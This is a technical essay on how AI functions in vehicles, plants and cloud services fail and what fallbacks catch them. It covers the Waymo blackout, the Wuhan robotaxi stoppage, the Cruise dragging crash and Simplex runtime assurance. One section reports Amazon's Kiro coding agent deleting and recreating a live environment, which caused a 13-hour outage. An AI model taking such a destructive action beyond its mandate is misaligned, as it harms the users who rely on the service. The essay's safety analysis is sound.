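| Normal | None | 3,860 | 1,175 |
| Normal | *TrackShield* | 4,007 | 1,162 |
| Attacked | None | 8,263 | 189,508 |
| Attacked | *TrackShield* | 12,047 | 36 |

In normal footage, the defence missed 147 more sightings, or about 1% of the total. A more sensitive setting missed 9,938 because it treated almost every normal frame as suspicious and deleted every new track.

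Under attack, the undefended tracker was late and reported hundreds of phantom objects per frame, which a timer or a simple count would reveal. The defended tracker was on time but missed 99.8% of the real sightings. Because its nearly empty list arrives on schedule, the planner receives what looks like a clear road, with no sign that the tracker has failed.

Gu and colleagues argue that punctual but degraded output still gives monitors and fallbacks a chance to respond, whereas a stalled pipeline leaves the car acting on old information. That holds only if the planner can detect that the list is unreliable. The tracker could attach a warning whenever it reaches a limit, but it did so on 11% of normal frames as well as on every attacked frame, so a car that stopped at every warning would stop constantly. A monitor could instead trigger the fallback when the warning persists for several frames,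 provided those frames fit within the tolerance time.

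## Finding what makes outputs disappear

A missing output may leave only a gap in the log, whereas a late one leaves a record of when each stage started and finished. It therefore helps to check which other units stopped producing outputs at the same time. If one driverless car stops in the road, the fault is probably in that car, but if 100 stop within a few minutes, they have probably lost something they share, such as a network or server, or received the same instruction.

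Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one event disables several supposedly independent units at once. It doesn't show up in average failure rates. Suppose each of 100 cars has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a given evening. On average, one car stops about every ten evenings. Now suppose the cars never break down on their own, but all rely on one server with the same one in 1,000 chance of failing. The average is still 0.1 stopped cars per evening, but all 100 now stop together about once every three years, which is too many for the one tow truck that could handle the first fleet.

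### Mapping what the function needs

To map the dependencies, an analyst takes an output from the hazard list and traces back through everything needed for it to arrive. For each item, the analyst records what stops without it, how long the function can continue without it, how many units would lose it at once, and what else would fail in the same event. The last is easy to get wrong because dependencies that look separate can rely on the same thing. For example, a phone mast and a depot's chargers have different owners but may draw power from the same substation.

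An event can also overload a dependency without breaking it. Driverless taxis often rely on remote assistance staff, who answer the cars' questions but usually don't steer them. Staff who keep up on a normal evening may fall far behind when every car has a question at once. The map should therefore include each dependency's capacity and the events that would make many units need it at the same time.

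A map for a fleet of driverless taxis might begin like this:

| Dependency | Shared by | Effect of losing it | What may fail in the same event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's battery and computer | One car | That car stops | Usually nothing |
| Software release | Every car that runs it | Many cars stop or misbehave together | The backup computer, if it runs the same release |
| Mobile network | Every car in the area | Cars can't ask questions or receive instructions | Traffic signals and depots, through the power supply |
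| Company's cloud servers | Whole fleet | Depends on what the cars can do alone | Passenger app and help line |
| Remote staff | Whole fleet | Cars with questions wait | Emergency hotline, if the same people answer it |
| Depot power | Cars based there | Cars can't charge, and may have nowhere to go | Traffic signals, mobile network |
| Model hosted by another company | All of that company's customers | Every function that uses the model stops | A backup model from the same company |

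The dependency in a row is dangerous when many cars share it and can't operate without it for long enough to get out of the way.

An AI function and its fallback can depend on the same system. A hospital's alert software may run on its own computer but still need the hospital's log-in server. If that server fails, the alerts stop on every ward, and the nurses may also lose access to the electronic records they would check instead.

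### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers contributed to congestion.

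The times below come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, one by Waymo (2026) and the other titled *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 pm | Waymo detects some dark signals; its cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car in the way |
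| About 3 pm | Waymo's own facilities lose power, and it starts calling cars back |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:36 pm | The first fire engine reaches another fire; a Waymo car blocks a later one |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

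Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the state's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, counted at least 63 retrievals. It also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, confusing the number of stops with the number of cars.

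Waymo argues that the 1,593 stops don't measure its effect on traffic, because some had ordinary causes such as a congested merge. That is reasonable, and the count also gives a two-minute stop the same weight as a 40-minute one. The city doesn't have the durations and locations, which would show much more. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had at first declined to give even the number of stops, citing trade secrets.

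Before Waymo explained the backlog, several experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that this might be the cause, or that the cars had rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo had managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's account points to the queue, though it doesn't rule out network trouble too. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Even if a blocked car gets a prompt answer, it can't move until the car in front does.

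Waymo kept the service running for nearly an hour after requests surged. At a city hearing in March 2026, its staff explained that the power company had expected to restore electricity sooner than it did, and that Waymo's protocol was to let passengers finish their trips, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The confirmation requests were a precaution from the early days of the service, when the fleet was smaller. Staff who can easily handle requests from a few dozen cars can be overwhelmed when hundreds send them at once.

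The company has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This should help a great deal, but the cars now depend on that marking, which adds a row to the dependency map. If someone marks the wrong region, the mistake could affect every car in it.

### How long the last car waits

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The figure dates from 17 February 2026, so the number on the night of the blackout may have been different. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) attributes the figure to Waymo's answers to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies about remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report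 from Markey's office, doesn't include the figure, but it records that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars. Without that rate, nobody outside Waymo can calculate how close its staff normally are to their limit.

An illustrative example shows how quickly a backlog can grow. Only the 70 staff come from Waymo, and the other numbers are invented. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 people can clear 140 a minute. Suppose a blackout raises the number of requests to 200 a minute for half an hour:

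Growth of the queue: 200 − 140 = 60 requests a minute

Requests waiting after 30 minutes: 60 × 30 = 1,800

Wait for the last of them: 1,800/140 ≈ 12.9 minutes

After five minutes, 300 requests are waiting and a new one takes more than two minutes to reach a person. The backlog depends heavily on how long each request takes to answer. At 20 seconds each, the staff can clear 210 a minute and no lasting backlog forms. At 40 seconds, they clear 105 a minute and the last car waits 27 minutes. Answers may well take longer in a blackout, because the scenes are more confusing.

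If each answer takes 30 seconds, Waymo would need 100 people to keep up with 200 requests a minute. Cutting the requests by 30% would lower that to 70 people, and software can make that cut much faster than a company can find 30 more trained people on a Saturday evening.

The example doesn't reproduce what happened in San Francisco, because a stopped car normally sends one request and waits. A queue of 1,800 requests would need about 1,800 waiting cars, more than twice as many as Waymo had in the area. If all 829 cars had sent a request at the same moment, 70 people would have answered them all in about six minutes, at 30 seconds per answer. Each car might have had to wait again at the next dark signal, but this doesn't explain how one car could hold up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Perhaps the answers took much longer, fewer people were available, or staff dealt with the wrong cars first.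 That car may also have needed someone to come and move it. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or the ratio of remote staff to cars, according to SFCTA.

Markey's report focuses more on the connection delay. For Waymo, this is about 150 milliseconds in each direction for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. The extra tenth of a second could matter if a moving car needed an immediate answer, but it makes no difference to a car that has been in a queue for ten minutes.

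Several companies told Markey's office that a car that can't reach its staff in time is often designed to enter a stable stopped state, called a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. Some of the cars in San Francisco instead waited at the junctions, possibly because their connections still worked. A car that checks only whether it is connected won't detect that nobody is answering, so it also needs a time limit on waiting for a reply.

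Adding staff or hurrying them also has risks. The report cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Cyprus Mail reported that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. A backup team in another building helps if the first building loses power, but it helps with a surge of questions only by adding people.

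### Delayed ambulances and fire crews

The city's emergency staff also had to wait for Waymo. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, its dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The ambulance crew first asked for the car to be moved at 5:28 pm, and at 5:55 staff called again to ask when help would arrive. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive directly. At the hearing, a city supervisor compared the wait of roughly 50 minutes with the 30 seconds he said the law requires.

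The hotline and the remote assistance for the cars probably failed for the same reason. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that the surge in remote assistance requests had also delayed the hotline. Waymo's figure of 70 staff includes the team that coordinates with emergency responders, which suggests that the two services share some staff. If so, the city couldn't rely on the hotline to get cars moved when many of them needed help at once.

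SFMTA describes an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, in which dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. That time, too, Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

SFMTA found 42 reports of incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved blocked public transport, and one vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency thinks these figures are too low because staff busy with the emergency didn't stop to write reports. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, but the city had documented at least four.

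The effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the blackout. Emergency calls were about 40% above average, mostly for reasons unrelated to driverless cars, and dark traffic signals would have slowed ambulances anyway. SFMTA acknowledges this, and its filing doesn't include the outcome for the patient the ambulance was going to. The evidence supports a 40-minute delay in one ambulance's arrival and obstruction at two fires, but doesn't establish that anyone was hurt as a result.

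Driverless cars have also obstructed emergency responders outside San Francisco. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", rejected the idea that such scenes are rare edge cases, and summoned developers to meetings by the end of the month. It threatened enforcement against companies that didn't address significant safety concerns.

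The letter gives no number of incidents and names no company, so it can't show how common the problem is. It also groups together failures that need different remedies. If a car drives into a fire scene because it doesn't recognise the cones, its output is wrong, and better training data could fix that. But better data might not help when the output is missing, as when a car recognises everything but blocks the street while it waits for an answer.

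### The Wuhan stoppage

The cars in San Francisco overloaded a dependency that was still working. In Wuhan, a large number of robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped during an ordinary evening. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Early the next day, they said they suspected a system failure and reported no injuries. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a video in which a traffic officer said that 100 or more cars were affected. He added that the doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

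One of these passengers, on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road, told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after the emergency button got a response, so at least this car could still move on command. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes another passenger, who reached a person within seconds of pressing the emergency button, then got out and walked away.

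Accounts of collisions differ. Police reported that nobody was hurt, which doesn't rule out damage to vehicles. Wang mentions online videos of rear-ended cars. Carscoops (2026) reports several collisions and about 200 stopped cars, twice the officer's minimum. Some rear-end collisions therefore seem likely, but there is no official count.

The explanations differ even more:

| Explanation | Who gave it | Basis |
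|---|---|---|
| System failure | Wuhan police | Preliminary judgement within hours |
| Network problem | Messages and staff of Apollo Go, to passengers | Not explained |
| Lost communication between the cars and Baidu's servers | Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University | Inference from the fact that many cars stopped together |
| A safety self-check that stopped the cars | Unnamed industry insider | Inference |
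| An order from Baidu engineers to stop and collect data | Unnamed source | Press reports that Baidu has not confirmed |

The reported order from the engineers is the most specific explanation. Carscoops attributes it to an unnamed source, while NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* presents it as a preliminary finding of the investigation. Both draw on the newspaper Nikkei Asia, so they aren't independent confirmation. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) instead gives the lost connection as the cause, without naming a source.

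The two explanations call for different remedies. If the cars lost their connection, they need to be able to leave the traffic lane without it, which a draft Chinese safety standard would require. If an engineer's command stopped them, the connection was working, and Baidu would need to limit how many cars one command can reach, for instance by sending it to five parked cars first. A fleet operator can take both precautions without knowing which explanation is right.

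The Baidu outage led China to stop issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, and regulators told local governments to carry out reviews, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add cars, start pilot projects or move into new cities. Baidu's service in Wuhan stayed suspended, but existing services elsewhere continued. Reuters could not immediately verify the freeze, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

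The industry-wide review ended in late June, and permits were gradually resuming by 23 July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Residents had been filming Apollo Go cars on Wuhan's streets since early July, some with safety drivers. In early August, about four months after the stoppage, customers in three outer districts could order rides again. FintecDaily reports that users in one district completed trips, while in another the app accepted orders but no car came.

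On 2 April, a city transport official promised to publish the findings. NOWnews reported that a final report was due by the end of May. But by 5 September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily, so other operators can't check whether their fleets have the same weakness.

### An agent that deleted a working service

Computing services fail for many ordinary reasons, and now AI agents with permission to change those services can make them fail too. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on a December 2025 interruption at Amazon Web Services, the cloud company. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. According to people familiar with the matter, the agent decided to delete and recreate the system's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

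Amazon disputed this account in *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI* (2026). It attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and argued that any other tool or a manual action could have caused the same problem. It said that only one service, which helps customers track their cloud spending, had failed in one region, and that it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. The company still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

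The two accounts are largely compatible. An agent chose a destructive command, and its permissions allowed it to run it. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same. But an analyst who accepts that explanation still has to put the agent on the dependency map, because every service the agent is allowed to delete depends on its judgement, and a wrong command can leave everyone who uses that service without its outputs.

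Losing the spending tracker for 13 hours did little damage because the tool poses no physical hazard. Suppose the same agent could delete the server that carries cooling commands to the chemical reactor in the earlier example, where the operators have ten minutes. No plan for rebuilding the server would be fast enough. The agent should be unable to delete the server without a person's approval, and the valve should open by itself when the commands stop.

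### When a provider withdraws a model

A hosted model can also become unavailable while every computer is working. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Customers who had built a product on either model lost access to it for 19 days. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the case as part of a de facto licensing system.

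Ordinary reliability planning doesn't prepare anyone for a 19-day outage. A service that promises 99.9% availability may be down for about 8.8 hours a year, so 19 days (456 hours) equals about 52 years of allowed downtime. Repeating the request a few seconds later, the usual remedy for a brief outage, is useless. A second data centre doesn't help either, because the order applied to the models wherever they ran.

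Customers could switch to another model, but the replacement may produce wrong outputs. Suppose a plant uses a hosted model to turn maintenance notes into a list of valves that need inspection. Another model may interpret the same abbreviations differently or leave out a field that the plant's software expects. If staff switch in a hurry, the list may be wrong even though it arrives on time. The plant therefore has to choose and test the replacement while the first model is still available, and repeat the tests when either model changes.

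The choice of replacement also matters. An older model from the same provider would have helped in June if it was still on sale, but not if the provider's whole service had failed. A rival's model helps if one company fails, but both companies may be subject to the same government. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, according to Lawfare. A model that the plant stores and runs on its own computers doesn't depend on a provider's service, but it needs the plant's own power supply and someone who can maintain it.

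## Choosing what happens when the AI function fails

A shuttle that loses its pedestrian detector has half a second to respond, so its designers have to choose the response in advance. The possible responses differ mainly in how much of the system must still work, and the table starts with the one that requires the least.

| Response | When it is right | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
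| Switch off | The equipment is safe without power or commands | Springs, gravity or brakes that act on their own | The machine is in flight, or people rely on the function |
| Hold the last output | Conditions change slowly | A strict time limit | The old output becomes wrong without any sign |
| Stop in place | Low speed, light traffic, help nearby | Brakes that work without the main computer | Others hit the vehicle, or it blocks the way |
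| Move to a safer place and stop | Stopping here is dangerous and the way is clear | Steering, perception and a correct map | The manoeuvre itself hurts someone |
| Continue with reduced function | What still works leaves enough margin | Automatic limits, such as a lower top speed | A second fault finds no reserve |
| Continue in full on a second system | No safe state is within reach | A second system with its own power, sensors and design | One event disables both |

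How long a held output stays usable depends on the machine. Leaving the reactor's cooling valve where it is for ten seconds hardly matters when the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute. A car has less time if its steering commands stop at 50 km/h, just as a straight road enters a bend with a radius of 100 metres. If the wheels stay straight, the car is 0.24 metres off course after half a second and 0.96 metres after one second. It has only 0.8 metres to spare on each side of its lane.

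Designers can combine several responses in one vehicle. In a regulatory filing, Cruise (2024), a driverless-taxi company, described five degraded states for its cars. With a harmless fault, the car finished its shift. With a tolerable one, it completed its trip under stricter limits and returned to the depot. With more serious faults, it pulled over, or a secondary system slowed it down while steering it clear of junctions. If the primary system failed completely, the car stopped quickly in its lane. This order is sensible because a car with little left working shouldn't attempt a complicated manoeuvre, but it means the worst failures leave the car wherever it happens to be.

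### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe design goes to a safe state when something fails, as when a cooling valve springs open after losing its signal. A fail-operational design keeps the function going after a failure, either to the end of the journey or for long enough to reach a safe state. An aircraft may need hours, while a driverless car on a motorway may need only ten or twenty seconds to reach the hard shoulder, but the car has to steer, brake and sense its surroundings during that time. In a conventional car, the driver can do this.

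A second computer helps much less if it can fail together with the first. Suppose each of two computers has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a trip. If the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in 100 million. If 1% of failures hit both computers, both fail on about one trip in a million, a hundred times as often.

According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for critical engineering work, the main common-cause concern in the nuclear industry's digital controls is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is design diversity, or building the second system differently from the first. Two copies of a detector with the same weights will miss the same pedestrian, and two different networks may too if they were trained on the same images.

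### When stopping is dangerous

The name "minimal risk condition" for a driverless car's stopped state is misleading because, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the risk need not be minimal. SAE J3016, which defines the term, requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and safety is outside its stated scope. Smith has pushed for years to add a minimum requirement to the definition. He says a car arguably doesn't belong in level 4, the class of vehicles that handle their own fallback, if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't.

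The danger of a stopped car depends on the traffic behind it. The technical report in Cruise's filing cites research in which drivers took about two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 26 metres to stop from 30 km/h, but 143 metres from 110 km/h. A driver on a quiet street will probably see the stopped car in time, but on an unlit fast road, dipped headlights may not reach far enough for the driver to stop before hitting it.

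The number of stopped cars matters too. If one car stops on a quiet street, other drivers can go around it until a recovery crew arrives. Suppose 100 cars stop at once, the company has five crews, and each recovery takes half an hour. The crews clear ten cars an hour, so the last car blocks its street for ten hours. The stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan involved at least 100 cars, although most of the San Francisco cars eventually drove on by themselves. A fleet operator therefore has to consider what happens if every car uses the same fallback in the same minute. A car that can creep to the kerb without help is then much more useful than one that waits for a crew.

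### A simple controller behind a capable one

Engineers often can't prove that a learned controller is safe, but they may be able to prove it for a much simpler one. The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, puts the two together with a switch between them. The general name for such designs is runtime assurance. It works as follows:

1. Engineers work out the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe.
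2. At regular intervals, the switch calculates the worst that the AI controller could do before the simple one could take over.
3. If the system would still be in the recoverable set, the AI controller keeps control. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.
4. In designs that allow it, the AI controller gets control back once the system has a comfortable margin again.

The recoverable set excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time.

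For example, a shuttle travelling at 50 km/h, with brakes that slow it at 6 m/s², needs 16.1 metres to stop. Suppose the switch checks every 0.1 seconds and the simple controller needs up to another 0.1 seconds to act. In those 0.2 seconds, a faulty AI controller could accelerate at, say, 2 m/s². The shuttle would cover 2.8 metres and reach 14.3 m/s, from which it needs 17.0 metres to stop. The switch must therefore act when an obstacle is 19.8 metres away. If both intervals are 0.5 seconds, the distance grows to 35.9 metres, and the simple controller will brake for many obstacles that the AI controller would have handled well.

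*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) applies this design to the software of a surveillance drone. On a test route, the fast but unproven controller took 10 seconds and could hit obstacles. The safe controller took 24 seconds, and the two combined took 14. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the safe controller took control 109 times, avoiding possible failures, while the fast one flew the drone more than 96% of the time.

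Like an AI function, a fallback can be unavailable when it is needed. The drone crashed 34 times because the computer did not run the safe controller soon enough, although the switch had made the right decision each time. If the 109 successful takeovers do not include these crashes, the fallback came too late in about a quarter of the emergencies. Desai and colleagues believe that an operating system with guaranteed timing would have prevented the crashes. The mathematical proof of safety assumed such timing, so it did not apply to the computer that ran the simulation.

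Hobbs and colleagues note that the safety proof doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers needn't repeat it after every retraining. They add that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a controller, not replace it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks the backup controller's behaviour during operation instead of requiring proof in advance that it is safe. Even a neural network can then serve as the backup, but the proof of safety depends entirely on those checks.

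### Flight tests on a modified F-16

Runtime assurance has already saved a pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

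A system like that takes control away from the pilot abruptly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler version on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. Their software mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The value of λ depends on how much margin would remain if the aircraft began the backup manoeuvre now. It is close to 0 when there is plenty of margin, which gives the pilot full control, and rises to 1 when there is none. Suppose the pilot commands a roll towards a forbidden area at 30 degrees a second and the backup commands a roll away from it at 10. At λ = 0.75 the two commands cancel out (0.25 × 30 = 0.75 × 10), and the aircraft doesn't roll.

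The test pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points over five flights. The aircraft stayed between the floor of 18,700 feet and the ceiling of 22,700 feet, and outside the forbidden airspace. It exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the software limited only the command and used too simple a model of how the aircraft responds. It also bobbed near the altitude limits as control passed back and forth.

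Fourteen successes out of 14 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 19%. The supervised controller was also a person, not an AI, and Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of technology. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) tested runtime assurance on neural networks flying real drones that imitated spacecraft motion. It reports that the networks and runtime assurance together coped with real-world disturbances.

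In all these designs, the switch depends on information about where the vehicle is and what is around it. An F-16 gets its altitude from instruments, and Desai and colleagues assume that the drone's position estimates are accurate and its obstacles are known. A car in a city has to detect the obstacles around it. If the switch gets its list of obstacles from the same detector as the planner, a pedestrian the detector misses is also missing from the safety calculation. The National Academies similarly point out that components that check whether a system is inside its intended operating conditions also make errors if they rely on machine learning.

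### Separate shutdowns in industrial plants

An industrial plant can avoid much of this problem by using a conventional shutdown that relies on a thermometer, which needs no training data. Suppose a reactor's AI controller lets the temperature climb dangerously once a year, and the shutdown fails one in every 100 times it is needed. The reactor then overheats about once in 100 years. But suppose one in ten of the controller's errors comes from a faulty temperature sensor that the shutdown also uses. The shutdown can't respond to those errors, so the reactor overheats about once in nine years.

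The shutdown therefore needs its own sensor, logic and way of cooling the reactor or stopping the reaction. This separation also lets engineers retrain the AI controller without proving the shutdown safe again. An intruder who takes over the controller can't disable the shutdown if no data connection leads to it. A rule such as "open the valve above this temperature" is also simple enough to test completely, which nobody can do with a neural network. *GURU* reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in an assessment, likewise expects physics-based models rather than learned ones in safety-significant roles.

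Like the switch in the Simplex design, the shutdown must also start early enough to work. If the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute and cooling takes three minutes to take effect, the shutdown has to start at least 6 °C below the limit. Starting it much earlier would interrupt production needlessly.

Separate electronics don't help if the controller and the shutdown system depend on the same pipes. If deposits have reduced the flow of cooling water, the controller can lose control of the temperature, and the shutdown system may then open a second valve on the same clogged supply. A shutdown system also covers only the hazard it measures, so one that measures temperature won't detect that the AI controller has added the wrong ingredient.

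### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A road vehicle that has to move to a safer place needs to perceive its surroundings, which may include a person it has just hit. At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman crossed 5th Street in San Francisco against the pedestrian signal. She passed in front of a driverless Cruise car, then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

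Cruise commissioned a technical report from the engineering consultancy Exponent and published it, partly redacted, in the filing mentioned above. The times below come from that report and are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; the car is 6.6 m from the point where it will hit her |
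| −0.3 s | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 s | The software orders braking and steering because something occupies the space ahead |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a degraded state, and the car begins to stop |
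| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, about 6 m further on |

The car reached 12 km/h while dragging the woman. Its software's rule was to keep the car where it was after a severe collision and to pull over after a milder one. To tell the two apart, the software estimated where the impact had occurred from the tracked positions of nearby objects. The woman was lying so low and so close that the car's lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and made the car pull over.

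The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end. But the map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, and this second error made the software reject the position and look for another one further on.

The fallback therefore relied on the same tracking that had just lost the pedestrian. Exponent found no failed sensor, computer or program that could have contributed. One of the side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track them. The software finally stopped the car because of a much cruder measurement, of how far each wheel had turned. Her legs had made one wheel turn by a different amount from the others, and the software treated the difference as a vehicle fault. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

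Exponent concludes that the car might not have been able to avoid the first impact, and that a careful human driver probably couldn't have. Koopman replies that physics did not rule out stopping in time. Exponent's calculation partly supports both. Braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented contact, but that was the moment the pedestrian landed in the lane, so the car would have had no time to react. The car would have had about two more seconds if its software had treated the Nissan's collision as a warning, but Cruise's software did not account for the possibility of the Nissan hitting her.

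They agree that an attentive human driver would have realised that something had happened and would not have made the second movement without checking. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff. It paused for only a twentieth of a second, and was already pulling over when the staff connected, within about five seconds. According to interview notes that Cruise's investigators couldn't verify, one of the remote staff had seen the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet.

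Waiting can also be dangerous, since a car that stays in a fast lane after a slight scrape may cause another crash. But on a city street with a limit of 40 km/h, waiting a few seconds would have added little risk. A reasonable rule is for the car to stay put after any collision unless evidence from outside the suspect perception system, such as a remote person's view or a sensor under the car, shows that the way is clear.

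California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of not disclosing the pull-over and the dragging. The law firm that investigated for Cruise found that employees had tried to show officials the full video, but that poor internet connections had probably interfered and nobody had pointed out the dragging. It found no evidence of intent to mislead.

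Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 vehicle systems and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company's cars had driven a little over five million miles. Over that distance, the chance of at least one such collision would be about 5% at a rate of one per 100 million miles, and about 39% at one per 10 million. Because one had already happened, the true rate was probably closer to one per 10 million miles, or even higher.

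### Returning to service

Resuming normal operation is easy when the cause of the interruption has gone, as when a drone has flown clear of an obstacle. In the traditional Simplex design, the simple controller keeps control permanently after taking over (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*). Newer designs hand control back, but the condition for returning to the normal controller must be stricter than the condition for leaving it, or the system will switch back and forth. The surveillance drone lands when its battery has barely enough charge to land, and its normal controller takes over again only when the charge is above 85%.

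A broken component calls for more caution, because a restart removes only some kinds of fault.

| Cause of the failure | Effect of a restart | Evidence to require before return |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit in memory | Removes it, if the computer reloads the weights | The checksum matches and the error doesn't recur |
| Defective processor | May hide it for weeks | Someone has replaced the processor; a passed test isn't enough |
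| Poisoned or badly trained model | None, because the same weights load again | A corrected model handles the recorded incident and many variations |
| Dirty or misaligned sensor | None | Someone has cleaned or recalibrated it and checked it against a known target |
| Overload | Clears the backlog until the load returns | The load has fallen, and units return in small groups |

A computer can retry once after a brief fault without human approval. If the fault comes back, the vehicle should stay out of service until a technician has found the cause, even if it runs well after the next restart. Under Cruise's similar rules, a car with a tolerated safety fault could finish its trip but was given no new ones until staff had repaired it.

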